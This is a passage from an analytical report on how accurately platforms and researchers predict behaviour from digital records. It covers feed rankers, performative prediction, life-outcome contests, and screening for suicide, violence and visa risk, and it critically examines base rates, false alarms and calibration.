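Feed SR needs about 80% fewer features than the old model because the transformer can learn many of them from the raw history. But some features still improved its predictions. Adding each post's popularity raised the AUC for predicting long looks by 2.5%, since one person's history does not show how others are reacting to a new post. Removing counts of past interactions between the member and other members lowered it by 0.3%. For members with fewer than ten recorded actions, adding an embedding of their profile raised it by more than 2%.

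Each tenfold increase in training computation raised the AUC for long looks by only about 0.009. Of the ways to make the model bigger, giving it longer histories helped most consistently.

The main evidence is a set of A/B tests, in which some members got the new ranker and others kept the old one:

| Members | Time spent | Likes, comments and reshares |
|---|---|---|
| All | +2.10% | +3.52% |
| Active daily | +2.38% | +4.07% |
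| Active weekly | +1.84% | +3.40% |
| Active monthly | +0.82% | +1.86% |
| New | No significant change | No significant change |

The gains were largest for the most active members, who give the model the most history to learn from.

Before building Feed SR, the team tried a language model. They gave it a text description of the post and the member's history, asked "Will the member click on this post?", and took the probability from its score for the answer "Yes". They also fine-tuned the model on this task. The approach looked promising in early offline tests but never beat the production ranker online.

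Hertel and colleagues give two reasons for the language model's accuracy problems. It did well on posts from outside a member's network but struggled with posts from within it, because the strength of a relationship is hard to express in a prompt. It also made poor use of numbers, such as a post's like count. Running the model took a lot of computing power too, since each post took hundreds of tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), whereas Feed SR represents a post and the member's response with two. The team mentions Llama 3 as a starting point, so a newer model might do better. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about the offline scores of language models in the previous section.

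LinkedIn also had to deal with data leakage. A member who spends more than 15 seconds on the first post in a visit is more likely to linger on the next ones, so in training the model could use the member's response to one post to predict their response to another from the same visit. It can't do this in live use, because it scores hundreds of candidates together before the member has seen any of them. The engineers fixed the problem by shuffling the order of posts within each visit in the training data.

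### Large commercial gains from uncertain predictions

A 2% gain can be worth a lot to a platform. If a million members each spend ten minutes a day on the feed, a 2.10% increase adds about 13 seconds each, or 3,500 hours a day in total, when the company can show advertisements. But the 2.10% measures the difference in people's behavior under two rankers, not how often either ranker predicted correctly.

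A ranker can be very useful even if it can't predict with confidence whether a member will react to any particular post. If a member would react to 2% of the candidate posts but reacts to 8% of those ranked at the top, the ranker has quadrupled the reaction rate, though the member still doesn't react to 92% of the top posts. Rare actions are even harder to predict. If X's users like 2% of the posts they see, X's note implies that the average predicted chance of a report is below 0.002%, or one in 50,000.

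A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the actions happen, so that, for example, actions given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. AUC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the posts, which stays the same if every probability is halved. But calibration does affect the ranking when a feed scores posts by a weighted sum of the probabilities of different actions. If a model predicts twice the true probability of a reply but gets the other actions right, the effect on the feed is the same as doubling the weight for replies.

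LinkedIn's sampling shows how such errors can arise. If members click on 1% of posts, and the training data keep every clicked post but only a tenth of the others, clicked posts make up 9.2% of the data. A model that fits these data perfectly will overestimate the click rate about ninefold. The platform knows the sampling rate, so it can correct the estimates.

Neither company's description includes a calibration figure. X's May documentation gives no measure of accuracy, and Hertel and colleagues report AUC only as a change from a baseline. The closest they come to a calibration figure is reporting that the model's average predicted score varied by only about 1%. That shows the scores were stable, but not that they were calibrated, because scores that were always twice too high would be just as stable.

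### When the feed shapes the behaviour it predicts

Platforms train their rankers on behaviour that earlier rankers helped to produce. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction for predictions that change the outcome they predict. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution, D, but in performative prediction the distribution depends on the model's parameters, θ, and is written D(θ). A platform that keeps retraining may settle on a model that is the best one for the data that model generates, even though a different model, with a different feed, might have served users better or made fewer errors.

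For example, suppose a user would like 6% of posts about football and 6% of posts about gardening, but the model starts with estimates of 6% and 3%. The feed fills with football posts, and the user likes 6% of them, as the model predicted. The estimate for gardening stays wrong because the user never sees any gardening posts. The model looks perfectly calibrated when measured only on the posts it shows. A year of football posts may also change the user's tastes by making them more interested in football.

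The loop reinforces whatever people react to, which may not be what they value. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues studied 715 X users (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, 2026). According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), they surveyed the users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared the answers with posts in each person's "Following" and "For You" feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to be amplified in "For You", and users were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with. X's formula counts an angry reply as a reply, so a model can predict engagement accurately and still fail to predict what a person wants to see.

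In LinkedIn's A/B tests, replacing one feed ranker with another changed the number of likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%. Both rankers were well developed, so the effect of ranking posts rather than showing them in random order is probably larger.

Another approach is to measure how much an item's position affects clicks. Suppose 10% of people click on an item in the top slot, but 6% would click on it in the second. The platform can then change the chance of a click by four percentage points by swapping two items. *Performative Power* (2022) proposes using this effect to measure a platform's ability to steer its users. *Performative Prediction* (2023) shows that the effect is a lower bound on that ability, provided that small changes to the scores can swap neighbouring items and that one person's clicks don't affect another's. The review also describes a randomised experiment that used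 a browser extension to estimate the effect of position on clicks in online search.

Recommendations can affect behaviour outside the feed too. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports a field experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but does not host them. Recommendations significantly increased the number of films people watched, by more than exposure to the titles could explain. A system that counts viewings of the films it recommended as correct predictions is therefore counting some viewings that it caused.

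None of these experiments measures how much of a ranker's accuracy comes from influence. To measure it, a platform could show some users randomly selected candidates and check the model's predictions on those. It would also have to compare users who had seen the ranked feed for months with users who had not, to see whether the feed had changed their tastes. X's code can withhold a fixed percentage of post–viewer pairs for experiments, but JOPR found that the default percentage is zero.

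## Everyday acts and life outcomes outside the platform

Social-media records best predict acts outside the platform when the person has already come close to announcing them. For example, likes on politicians' posts predict party choice well. For outcomes that people seldom announce in advance, such as eviction or early death, researchers have mostly used far richer data than posts, and even then their predictions have been only modestly accurate.

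### Which places a person visits

Han Veiga and Eickhoff (2016), in *Privacy Leakage through Innocent Content Sharing in Online Social Networks*, tried to predict from people's posts whether they would visit a type of place, such as a sushi restaurant or a nightclub. They collected 1.1 million tweets, 18,000 Instagram posts and 99,000 check-ins on Foursquare, a location service, from 618 people. They based the predictions on the tweets and Instagram posts, and used the check-ins as the record of where people went.

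They trained boosted decision trees on weighted word counts, with a separate yes/no classifier for each of 37 venue types that 25 to 35% of the users had visited. This range excluded broad types such as "Food", which nearly everyone had visited, and rare ones such as South Tyrolean restaurants, which almost nobody had.

To see how accuracy grows with the number of posts, the researchers started with one random post per person and added more. Some classifiers reached their best accuracy after as few as 750 posts, others needed many more, and a third group hardly improved however many were added. Classifiers tended to improve faster for the venue types that people mentioned often.

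Some posts reveal much more than others. A tweet about needing to get to the gym is better evidence of a gym visit than one about the sunshine. Han Veiga and Eickhoff scored each post as

informativeness = λ × novelty + (1 − λ) × relevance

Relevance adds up how heavily the classifier relies on each word in the post. Novelty is high when the person has not used those words before. The researchers then gave the classifiers only 50 posts per person, chosen in different ways:

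| How the 50 posts were chosen | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 53% | 9% | 0.15 |
| By novelty alone (λ = 1) | 43% | 12% | 0.19 |
| By relevance alone (λ = 0) | 44% | 40% | 0.42 |
| Mostly by relevance (λ = 0.1) | 47% | 42% | 0.44 |

For some venue types, 50 well-chosen posts gave better predictions than a person's whole timeline. For cocktail bars, the F1 score was 0.56 with the chosen posts and 0.31 with the whole timeline.

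If 30% of users have visited a type of place, a program that flags everyone has a precision of 30%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.46, slightly above the classifiers' 0.44. The classifiers still found a signal, since 47% of the people they flagged had visited the place, about one and a half times the base rate.

The study also did not forecast visits, because Han Veiga and Eickhoff sampled posts from the whole timeline, and a post could come after the visit it helped to predict. They note that users can share their check-ins on Twitter but do not describe removing such tweets. Some timelines may therefore have included tweets reporting the visits being predicted, which would help explain why often-mentioned places were easier to learn.

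### Likes and party choice

The clearest evidence on voting comes from Denmark. In *Parsimonious data*, Kristensen, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2017) surveyed 3,050 people and asked them to log in with Facebook, which gave the researchers the public IDs of 1,216. They then looked up which posts by Danish parties and politicians these people had liked since January 2015. They analysed the 659 who had liked at least one such post and said they would vote for one of the nine parties in parliament.

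| Information about each person | Right party out of nine | Right side, left or right |
|---|---|---|
| 19 survey items on background, values and political issues | 35.8% | 80.3% |
| The latest political like | 43.9% | 81.3% |
| All political likes | 60.9% | 90.1% |
| All political likes, people with at least seven | 70.8% | 96% |

Adding the survey items to all the likes raised accuracy only from 60.9% to 62.0%, which is within the margin of error. Kristensen and colleagues conclude that a few relevant traces can predict as well as hundreds of miscellaneous ones. Using one like per person, they distinguished left from right with an AUC of 0.80. Kosinski and colleagues had reached 0.85 for Democrat against Republican using each volunteer's whole list of likes.

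Consistent likes were the most informative. Among people with at least seven political likes, naming the party each person had liked most often was right for 64%, and for 91% of the 153 who had given at least four-fifths of their likes to one party.

The comparison between one like and the survey is less reliable. The survey model's margin of error (2.9 points) corresponds to a sample of about 1,050 people, while the margin for the single like (3.8 points) fits the 659. The survey model was therefore probably tested on many people who had never liked a political post and whose votes may be harder to predict. The researchers also compare their results with random guessing among nine parties, which would be right 11% of the time. Always guessing the Social Democrats, the largest party with 26% of the vote in 2015, would be a stronger baseline.

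Kristensen and colleagues compared people's likes with the party they named in a survey, not with observed votes, and left out anyone who named none of the nine parties. The study therefore doesn't show whether likes can predict who will vote or who will change their mind before an election. Many people probably like a party's posts because they have already chosen it, in which case their likes only reveal that choice. The method also covers only people who like political posts, about 1.3 million Danes or 23% of the population.

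### Grades, evictions and lost jobs

The best-known test of predicting outcomes that take years to unfold is a contest based on the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which has followed American families with a child born around 2000. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the result. The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. The data came from interviews with parents, teachers and the children, along with home visits and cognitive tests.

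The teams had to predict six outcomes when the child was 15: the child's school grades and perseverance ("grit"), and whether the family suffered material hardship, was evicted, or had a main carer who lost a job or took part in job training. They received these outcomes for half of the families and predicted them for the rest.

The organisers scored entries by R², which is 0 for predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect predictions. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error was only about 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average, and at 0.05 it was about 2.5% smaller.

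A simple regression did almost as well using the mother's ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, plus the outcome or a close proxy for it when the child was nine. The teams' methods varied widely, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. For eviction, job loss and job training, the largest errors were for the families that experienced the event.

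### Why the families were hard to predict

Some of the organisers then interviewed members of 40 of the families. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023), a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, reports the 114 interviews. The researchers deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the best team's prediction, but the lead interviewer did not know which children these were.

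They divide the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Suppose 100 children have identical records up to age nine, and their grade averages at 15 range from 1.5 to 4.0 with a mean of 2.9. Any program must give all 100 the same prediction, and the best one is 2.9. The spread of the children around 2.9 is the irreducible error. If the program predicts 2.6 because it learned from too few similar children, the gap between 2.6 and 2.9 adds learning error.

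The interviews suggest several sources of irreducible error:

- **Later events.** Charles (all names are pseudonyms) had a predicted average of 3.15 and reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved from the family dining room to the basement, where he played video games. His mother ended the arrangement and his grades recovered.
- **Missing information.** Lola had a predicted average of 3.04 and reported 3.75. An elderly neighbour looked after her before school, and her grandparents gave her an address that got her into a better one. The survey had not measured this network.
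- **Coarse answers.** Hennessey had a predicted average of 2.71 and reported 1.25. At nine she had described herself as "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option available. Their relationship involved physical fights and calls to the police.

Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that would have fixed the predictions. Adding people to the sample reduces learning error but not irreducible error. Adding variables can reduce irreducible error, but it can also increase learning error because the model has more patterns to learn from the same number of people. A model with 1,000 variables that allowed every pair to interact would have to estimate 500,500 separate effects.

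"Irreducible" here means irreducible with the given data. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues in reply that nobody can call an outcome unpredictable without specifying the information available. Lundberg and colleagues' definition already allows for this, since they treat the variables as part of the task. In practice, someone with different data, such as a social-media company, faces a different irreducible error, which could be larger or smaller.

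### Deaths and births in national registers

Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) argue in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* that accurate predictions about individuals are possible when the data are detailed enough. Their model, life2vec, is a transformer trained on Danish government registers. It treats a life as a text in which each event, such as a salary payment or a hospital diagnosis, is a short sentence with a date. It used events from 2008 to 2015 to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die in the next four years.

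The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct predictions among people who died and among people who survived. Guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 49.6% | 0.13 |
| Age and sex only | 55.5% | 0.16 |
| Logistic regression on counts of events | 63.9% | 0.20 |
| Recurrent neural network | 77.8% | 0.40 |
| life2vec | 78.8% | 0.44 |

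Taken together, the scores imply that deaths made up about 8% of the test sample, and that the model flagged about 69% of the people who died and 12% of the survivors. About a third of the people it flagged therefore died, so the 78.8% is not the chance that a flagged person will die. In the general population, the four-year death rate at these ages is probably below 2%. At 2%, the same recall and false-positive rate would mean that only about one flagged person in nine died.

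The supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* also reports how well life2vec predicted emigration. Its F1 score was 0.13, compared with 0.05 for random guessing. The scores imply that only about 7% of the people it flagged left the country.

Much of life2vec's accuracy in predicting deaths came from data that platforms rarely hold. Its F1 score fell from 0.44 to 0.34 without health records, and to 0.31 when job details were also removed. Savcisens and colleagues stress that life2vec is a research prototype and, in their supplement, rule out using it to judge individuals.

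Registers also reliably record whether someone has a child. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in 2021–2023. One version used a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people, and the other used registers covering everyone in that age group, about 5.9 million people.

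| Data | Share who had a child | Best model's precision | Best model's recall | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | 15% | 55% | 64% | 0.59 |
| Survey | 22% | 91% | 66% | 0.76 |

The survey data gave better predictions than the larger register dataset. Part of this advantage came from the survey's higher share of parents, but its F1 was still 0.63 after the researchers matched the shares. Both winning models were boosted decision trees. A transformer and a fine-tuned language model, each given people's life histories from the registers, reached 0.57. Extra training data hardly improved the register model beyond about 100,000 people.

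The survey's main advantage was its questions about people's plans. A model that used only whether and when people intended to have a child scored 0.64, and 62% of the submitted models did not beat it. Two strong models became much less accurate when the researchers retrained them without the answers about intentions.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error came from chance. They simulated people whose births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and chance, including the month of conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure. The best possible F1 was between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the dataset and on how many births they attributed to failed contraception, so biological chance explains only part of the error. The simulation leaves out other chance events, such as a break-up or a lost job, so the highest achievable F1 is probably lower.

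The models in all three studies learned from outcomes in the same period as the ones they predicted, which a forecaster could not do. The Dutch teams, for instance, trained on births from 2021–2023 in some households and predicted births from the same years in others. A forecaster at the end of 2020 would have had to learn from earlier births, and the pandemic or a change in the economy could have made those a worse guide.

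### Recent work on jobs, moves and votes

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have come closer to forecasting such events, but the closest ones do not use social-media posts. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a long-running German household survey. The model received a history cut off at a random point and had to predict the next event, such as a job change, a marriage or a diagnosis.

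The language model named the right event 61.6% of the time, against 58.2% for boosted trees. When the person's age at the event also had to be right, the figures were 35.3% and 15.0%, so the language model's main advantage was in predicting timing. Like the Bluesky contest, the test assumes that something happens next. It also does not reserve a later calendar period for testing.

Work on voting has a similar limitation. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) reconstructs votes from people's demographic profiles, not their posts.

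Two studies do use posts, but for other purposes. *EVOLVE-X* (2025) forecasts how a Facebook user's posts will develop, based on 5,000 posts by 500 users, including celebrities, journalists and friends of the researchers. It reports perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and a model that does this well may still fail to foresee a new job. *Automated Data Enrichment using Confidence-Aware Fine-Grained Debate among Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) uses language models to detect life events that people mention in posts, such as losing a job, buying a house or moving. Researchers could test forecasts against such labels on later posts, but the labels would miss everyone who changes jobs without mentioning it.

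### What richer data imply for social-media records

The survey and register results give reason to doubt that posts and likes can predict most life outcomes accurately. A typical timeline lacks the data on income, diagnoses and previous outcomes that accounted for much of the predictive accuracy in those studies. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that digital records may be less useful for prediction than surveys, even when they contain many more variables. A platform's huge number of users is unlikely to make up for this, since the Dutch register model gained little accuracy from its last few million people.

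Very different methods also reached similar scores in the American and Dutch contests, and so did language models of very different sizes when they ranked purchases in *Vela*. This suggests that the data limited accuracy more than the algorithms did, so a better model may not help much with the same kind of records.

The inference is limited, however, because none of these studies tested social-media data on the same people and outcomes. Their scores come from different measures, and predicting a child's grades six years ahead is much harder than predicting next month's shopping. Lundberg and colleagues expect better results when the gap is short, or when a person's past behaviour is a good guide to the same behaviour in future. Fantasy football in Goel and Goldstein's study is an example, since most players came back the next year.

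Social-media records also have the advantage over the surveys of being updated daily. The American survey stopped at age nine, six years before the outcome, so it could not include Charles's move to the basement. His posts or gaming activity might have revealed it within days, but a platform could use that information only after the move, which would leave it weeks instead of years to predict his grades.

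Posts can also contain stated plans, which were the strongest evidence in the Dutch survey. But everyone in the survey was asked about their plans, while posts include only the plans users choose to mention. Someone who posts about trying for a baby or applying for jobs abroad may be easy to predict, but most people who do these things may never post about them.

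## Screening for rare harms: suicide, violence and security threats

The outcomes that hospitals, police and border agencies most want to predict are among the rarest, so false alarms are an even bigger problem here than in predicting sexual orientation from Facebook likes.

Suppose 100 of a platform's million users are true cases, and a program catches 80 of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. That is 49,995 people wrongly flagged, so only about one in 626 of the program's flags (0.16%) would be correct.

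### How much the group matters

Real programs for predicting suicide do somewhat worse than this. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies, mostly of health records and official registers rather than social-network posts. In studies that followed a group of people over time, the programs flagged 45% of those who died by suicide and 5% of those who did not.

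A flag was therefore about nine times as common among true cases as among others. A flag multiplies the odds that a person is a true case by this number, called the likelihood ratio. If 2% of a group will die, the odds are 2 to 98 before a flag and 18 to 98 after it, which gives a precision of 16%. The table applies the same recall and false-positive rate to groups of 100,000 people, using one-year base rates that Spittal and colleagues took from earlier research.

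| Group and outcome | Base rate | True cases flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population, suicide | 0.01% | about 5 | 5,000 | 0.09% |
| Patients leaving a psychiatric hospital, suicide | 0.5% | 225 | 4,975 | 4% |
| Patients leaving hospital after self-harm, suicide | 2% | 900 | 4,900 | 16% |
| Patients leaving hospital after self-harm, further self-harm | 16% | 7,200 | 4,200 | 63% |

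The program is equally good in every row. Precision rises from 0.09% to 63% because the hospital has already screened out most low-risk people, and because further self-harm is much more common than suicide. The first row applies to a platform that screens all its users.

Even the higher figures overstate how well screening would work in practice, because they allow a full year for the outcome to occur, and staff need to know who is in danger in the next few weeks. After discharge from a psychiatric hospital, 6.5% of patients harm themselves within a year, but only 2.1% within four weeks. A test with a likelihood ratio of nine would therefore have a precision of 38% over the year and 16% over the four weeks.

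Published scores can look much better than this because of how researchers choose their samples. Many studies compare known cases with a set of other patients, often in equal numbers. For self-harm, Spittal and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.93 and a recall of 82% in such studies, compared with 0.80 and 46% in studies that followed a whole group. They judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias. Another review, *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data* (2024), found that reported precision for suicidal thoughts and behaviour averaged 41% but ranged from 2% to 100%. Differences in the share of cases in each sample probably explain much of that range.

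### Depression in posts

Depression is far more common than suicide, so an equally accurate screening tool would raise fewer false alarms for each true case. In *Text-Based Depression Prediction on Social Media Using Machine Learning*, Phiri, Makowa and colleagues (2025) put the number of people affected at more than 350 million, over 4% of the world's population.

Eichstaedt and colleagues (2018) tested whether Facebook posts reveal depression, using the posts and medical records of 683 consenting patients at an American emergency department. For each of the 114 patients with a recorded diagnosis of depression, they included about five without one. A classifier that used only posts from before the first recorded diagnosis reached an AUC of 0.69, and one limited to the last six months of those posts reached 0.72. According to *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and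 Worry*, 0.70 is the threshold for "sufficient" discrimination. In a post reproduced in *Social Impact of Psychological Research on Well-Being Shared in Social Media*, the research team called the method a "(rough) screening technology".

If we again assume that scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, then at an AUC of 0.72, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of people without depression finds about 21% of those with it. Among the study's patients, one in six of whom had the diagnosis, 45% of those flagged would have depression. In a population where one person in 20 has it, that share would be about 18%.

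*Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* (2019) linked about 20 million words of Facebook posts by 999 consenting patients to their medical records. Adding the posts to demographic facts improved predictions for 18 of 21 categories of illness, with especially good results for diabetes and mental illness. *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images posted to Facebook* (2020) reports that programs could distinguish people with schizophrenia-type or mood disorders from healthy volunteers more than a year before their first psychiatric hospitalisation. That comparison is easier than screening, because a screening program would also have to separate future patients from people who are unhappy, grieving or mildly ill.

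### Labels from users' own statements

Most researchers have no access to medical records, so many search for posts such as "I was diagnosed with depression", count the people who wrote them as cases and treat other users as healthy. This shortcut inflates measured accuracy.

People who announce a diagnosis probably also write more about therapy, medication and symptoms than people who keep theirs private. A classifier can learn to recognise this openness instead of the illness, even if the announcement itself is deleted, because the related vocabulary remains. Many of their posts also come after the diagnosis, when they already know they have the illness. Suppose a tenth of depressed users mention their diagnosis, and a classifier recognises 90% of them but only 20% of the other depressed users. A test on self-declared cases would give a recall of 90%, but recall across all depressed users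 would be 27%. Cohen and Ruths found the same problem with politics, where classifiers did much better on people who declared a party than on ordinary users.

The comparison group also includes people with depression who have never mentioned it. Counting them as healthy makes measured accuracy too low, as did counting some gay men as straight in Kosinski and colleagues' labels. It also trains the classifier to treat people who don't mention their depression as healthy.

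Chancellor and De Choudhury (2020) reviewed 75 studies from 2013 to 2018 in *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media*. They found no standard process for validating such work, and worried that researchers seldom considered whether their labels captured the condition they claimed to predict. A later review, *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users* (2024), adds that the users in an early Twitter dataset on depression were not representative of the population.

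Better labels do not solve the problem of artificial samples. In *Forecasting the onset and course of mental illness with Twitter data*, Reece, Reagan and colleagues (2017) collected depression histories directly from participants and reported that their models compared favourably with family doctors, though the doctors' results came from a different population. Of the 204 participants, 105 had depression, so the models' precision would be far lower among the public.

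Recent meta-analyses have not removed these difficulties. *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, by Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), included only studies with standard depression labels because weak labels had made earlier reviews unreliable. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, by Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), pooled 50 independent studies of speech and writing, with an average precision of 78%, recall of 76% and balanced accuracy of 71%.

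The last two figures imply a false-positive rate of about 34%. At that rate, precision could reach 78% only if about 60% of the people tested were depressed. In a population where 5% are depressed, about one flag in ten would be correct. This estimate is rough because each average covers a different set of studies, but it suggests that the 78% is a poor guide to precision when screening the public.

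### Facebook's suicide alerts

Facebook's system tries to detect people who are expressing suicidal thoughts now, which is easier than forecasting who will have them. In November 2017 the company announced that it was expanding its use of software that scans posts and live videos for signs of such thoughts, including comments from friends asking whether the person is all right. Trained reviewers check what the software finds and can offer the person sources of help or contact the emergency services. The expansion did not include the European Union.

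Facebook said at the time that the system had led to more than 100 checks by emergency services in a month. A year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had helped emergency workers reach about 3,500 people in the past year.

These numbers are counts of responses, and they do not show how many posts the software flagged by mistake, how many of the 3,500 people were in immediate danger, or how many people in danger the software missed. To find out whether the alerts saved lives, researchers would need to compare, for example, suicide rates in places that received the system earlier and later. Even that might not detect a real benefit, because the system reached few people compared with the number of suicides.

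The alerts have an advantage over the programs in the table because a post that says goodbye to friends is much stronger evidence than a person's general vocabulary. The likelihood ratio can therefore be far higher than ten, but the method can only help people who write something recognisable.

### Chicago's list

Between 2012 and 2019, the Chicago Police Department used a series of models to estimate who would be involved in a shooting. The first version of its Strategic Subject List relied entirely on networks, using a version of the contact vote with shared arrests as the ties instead of friendships. It counted how many of a person's co-arrestees later became homicide victims, and how many of the co-arrestees' other co-arrestees did. Only links from the past five years counted, and recent ones had more weight.

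*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a study from the research organisation RAND, evaluated this version. In March 2013 the police put 426 people on the list. Over the next year, 405 people died by homicide in Chicago, and three of them were on the list, so recall and precision were both about 0.7%.

The list picked out people in unusual danger. Three of the 426 people on it died, about 47 times the city's average rate. Saunders and colleagues give a figure of 233 times, but that compares the list with residents who had no criminal record. The rate was only about twice that of the 17,754 other people with at least one link to a homicide victim, and with three deaths even that difference could be due to chance.

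Saunders and colleagues compared people on the list with similar people who had been left off, and found no significant difference in their risk of becoming a victim of a shooting or homicide. People on the list were nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although this is based on nine arrests among them and five in the comparison group. The police attributed the difference to officers checking the list for possible suspects after a shooting, even though the model was meant to find likely victims.

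Police use of the list also makes the model harder to test. The later versions predicted whether someone would be a "party to violence", as either victim or offender. If officers look first at people on the list, they will probably arrest those people more often, and the predictions will appear more accurate. According to Saunders and colleagues, the developers said that 29% of the top 400 people on an improved list were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is much higher than 0.7%, but it covers a longer period and a broader outcome, and some of it may come from arrests that the list encouraged.

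District commanders received little guidance on what to do with the names on the list. Saunders and colleagues observed 48 presentations at police management meetings, and more than two-thirds did not mention the list. Most commanders told officers to make more contact with the people on it.

Chicago's risk-scoring programme grew anyway. The city Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that everyone arrested in the previous four years received a score, and that 399,412 people had one by July 2018. The scores could cover people arrested for minor non-violent offences, but not people with gunshot wounds who had never been arrested. By its fifth version, the model no longer used shared arrests and relied on factors such as age, past arrests and past shooting injuries.

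The inspector general's office judged the scores unreliable. The police did not update them between August 2016 and January 2019, and the models counted arrests even when the person was never convicted. Officers also misunderstood the scores. One district intelligence officer said that everyone with a score was a gang member, but the department's data confirmed this for 16.3% of them. Senior staff said that no outside agency had access, but the county sheriff, the mayor's office and prosecutors had received scores. KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims* reports that police also used the scores to choose people for targeted arrests. The department ended the programme in November 2019, and neither the police nor RAND had evaluated the second to fifth versions.

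### Travellers and visa applicants

In 2017 ICE asked companies for software that would use social media and other data to automatically judge whether visa applicants would contribute to society and whether they intended to commit crimes or acts of terrorism. That November, 54 computer scientists and other specialists wrote to the Department of Homeland Security to object. They argued that no computational method could reliably measure such traits, and that even the best models make too many errors when predicting rare events. The next year ICE dropped the requirement for automated prediction and sought human analysts instead.

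US visa screening, which has since expanded, also relies on people reading social-media profiles. In June 2025 the State Department told consular officers to examine the whole public online presence of applicants for student and exchange visas, according to the University of Washington's *Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants*. The checks expanded to applicants for H-1B skilled-worker visas that December, and to religious workers and fiancé(e)s of US citizens in March 2026. The State Department's *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2026) added foreign journalists and some professionals from Canada and Mexico from 1 October, and told these applicants to make all their social-media profiles public.

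Visitors from the 42 countries whose citizens can make short trips without a visa face a lighter rule. US Customs and Border Protection gave notice in December 2025 that it would require them to list five years of social media, but the question was still optional as of 3 December 2026 (van der Velde, 2026, *The ESTA social media requirement is still a proposal*). The agency had tried a similar change in 2021 and 2022 and removed it after a review by the White House budget office. In May 2026 an official described a narrower plan in which the amount visitors must disclose would depend on their other answers.

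Screening applicants for violent intent has the same problem. If 20 in a million applicants intended serious violence, and officers identified 16 of them while wrongly suspecting only 1% of the rest, they would suspect about 10,000 innocent people. Only 0.16% of their suspicions would be right.

The real figures are hard to measure. Officers can discover that they wrongly admitted someone, but seldom that they wrongly refused someone, because the government cannot learn whether an applicant who never entered the country would have done harm there. Applicants can also delete posts before making a profile public, and those planning an attack have the strongest reason to do so.

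Some screening does not seem to target a rare harm. Bloomberg Law's *State Department Expands Social Media Vetting for Visa Seekers* (2026) reports that the H-1B checks focused on people who had worked in misinformation, fact-checking and content moderation. Officers can identify such people quite accurately from their profiles, but this is no evidence that they can identify dangerous people.

### The case for triage

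Defenders of screening reply that a flag is only a reason to look more closely. A clinic that can telephone only 5% of its patients needs some way to choose them. In one study that Spittal and colleagues discuss, the 5% of mental-health patients with the highest scores accounted for 48% of the suicides in the next 90 days. Calling them would reach nearly ten times as many of the patients who died by suicide as calling the same number at random.

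Triage can also be worth the money. Spittal and colleagues describe a simulation study of algorithms that wrongly flag 5% of patients. In that study, contact and follow-up could be cost-effective if the algorithm's recall was at least 17%, and cognitive behavioural therapy if recall was at least 36%. The average recall of 45% meets both conditions.

The best evidence for triage comes from Chicago. In *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (2022), Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues used police records to predict who would be shot. They predicted victims rather than shooters because police often fail to identify the shooter and may be biased in whom they arrest. Their model used more than 1,400 facts about each person, including the histories of people involved in the same incidents. It made forecasts for 327,181 people with recent police contact,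 using only information available beforehand.

Almost 17% of the 500 people at highest predicted risk became shooting victims in the next 18 months, compared with 0.9% of everyone with a forecast. Heller and colleagues calculate that a service able to halve that risk would be worth up to $190,900 per person. But the 500 included only about 2% of the city's 4,244 victims in that period. The model also missed people without recent police contact. It made forecasts for 78% of the Black men who became victims, but for half or fewer of the victims in other groups.

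Whether triage is justified depends partly on what happens to people who are wrongly flagged. Heller and colleagues favour using their model to offer social services, where a mistake means someone gets help they did not need. They warn of legal, ethical and practical barriers to using it for law enforcement. The earlier list served both purposes, and the inspector general's office found that people who received a warning visit because of their score could face harsher charges if police arrested them again.

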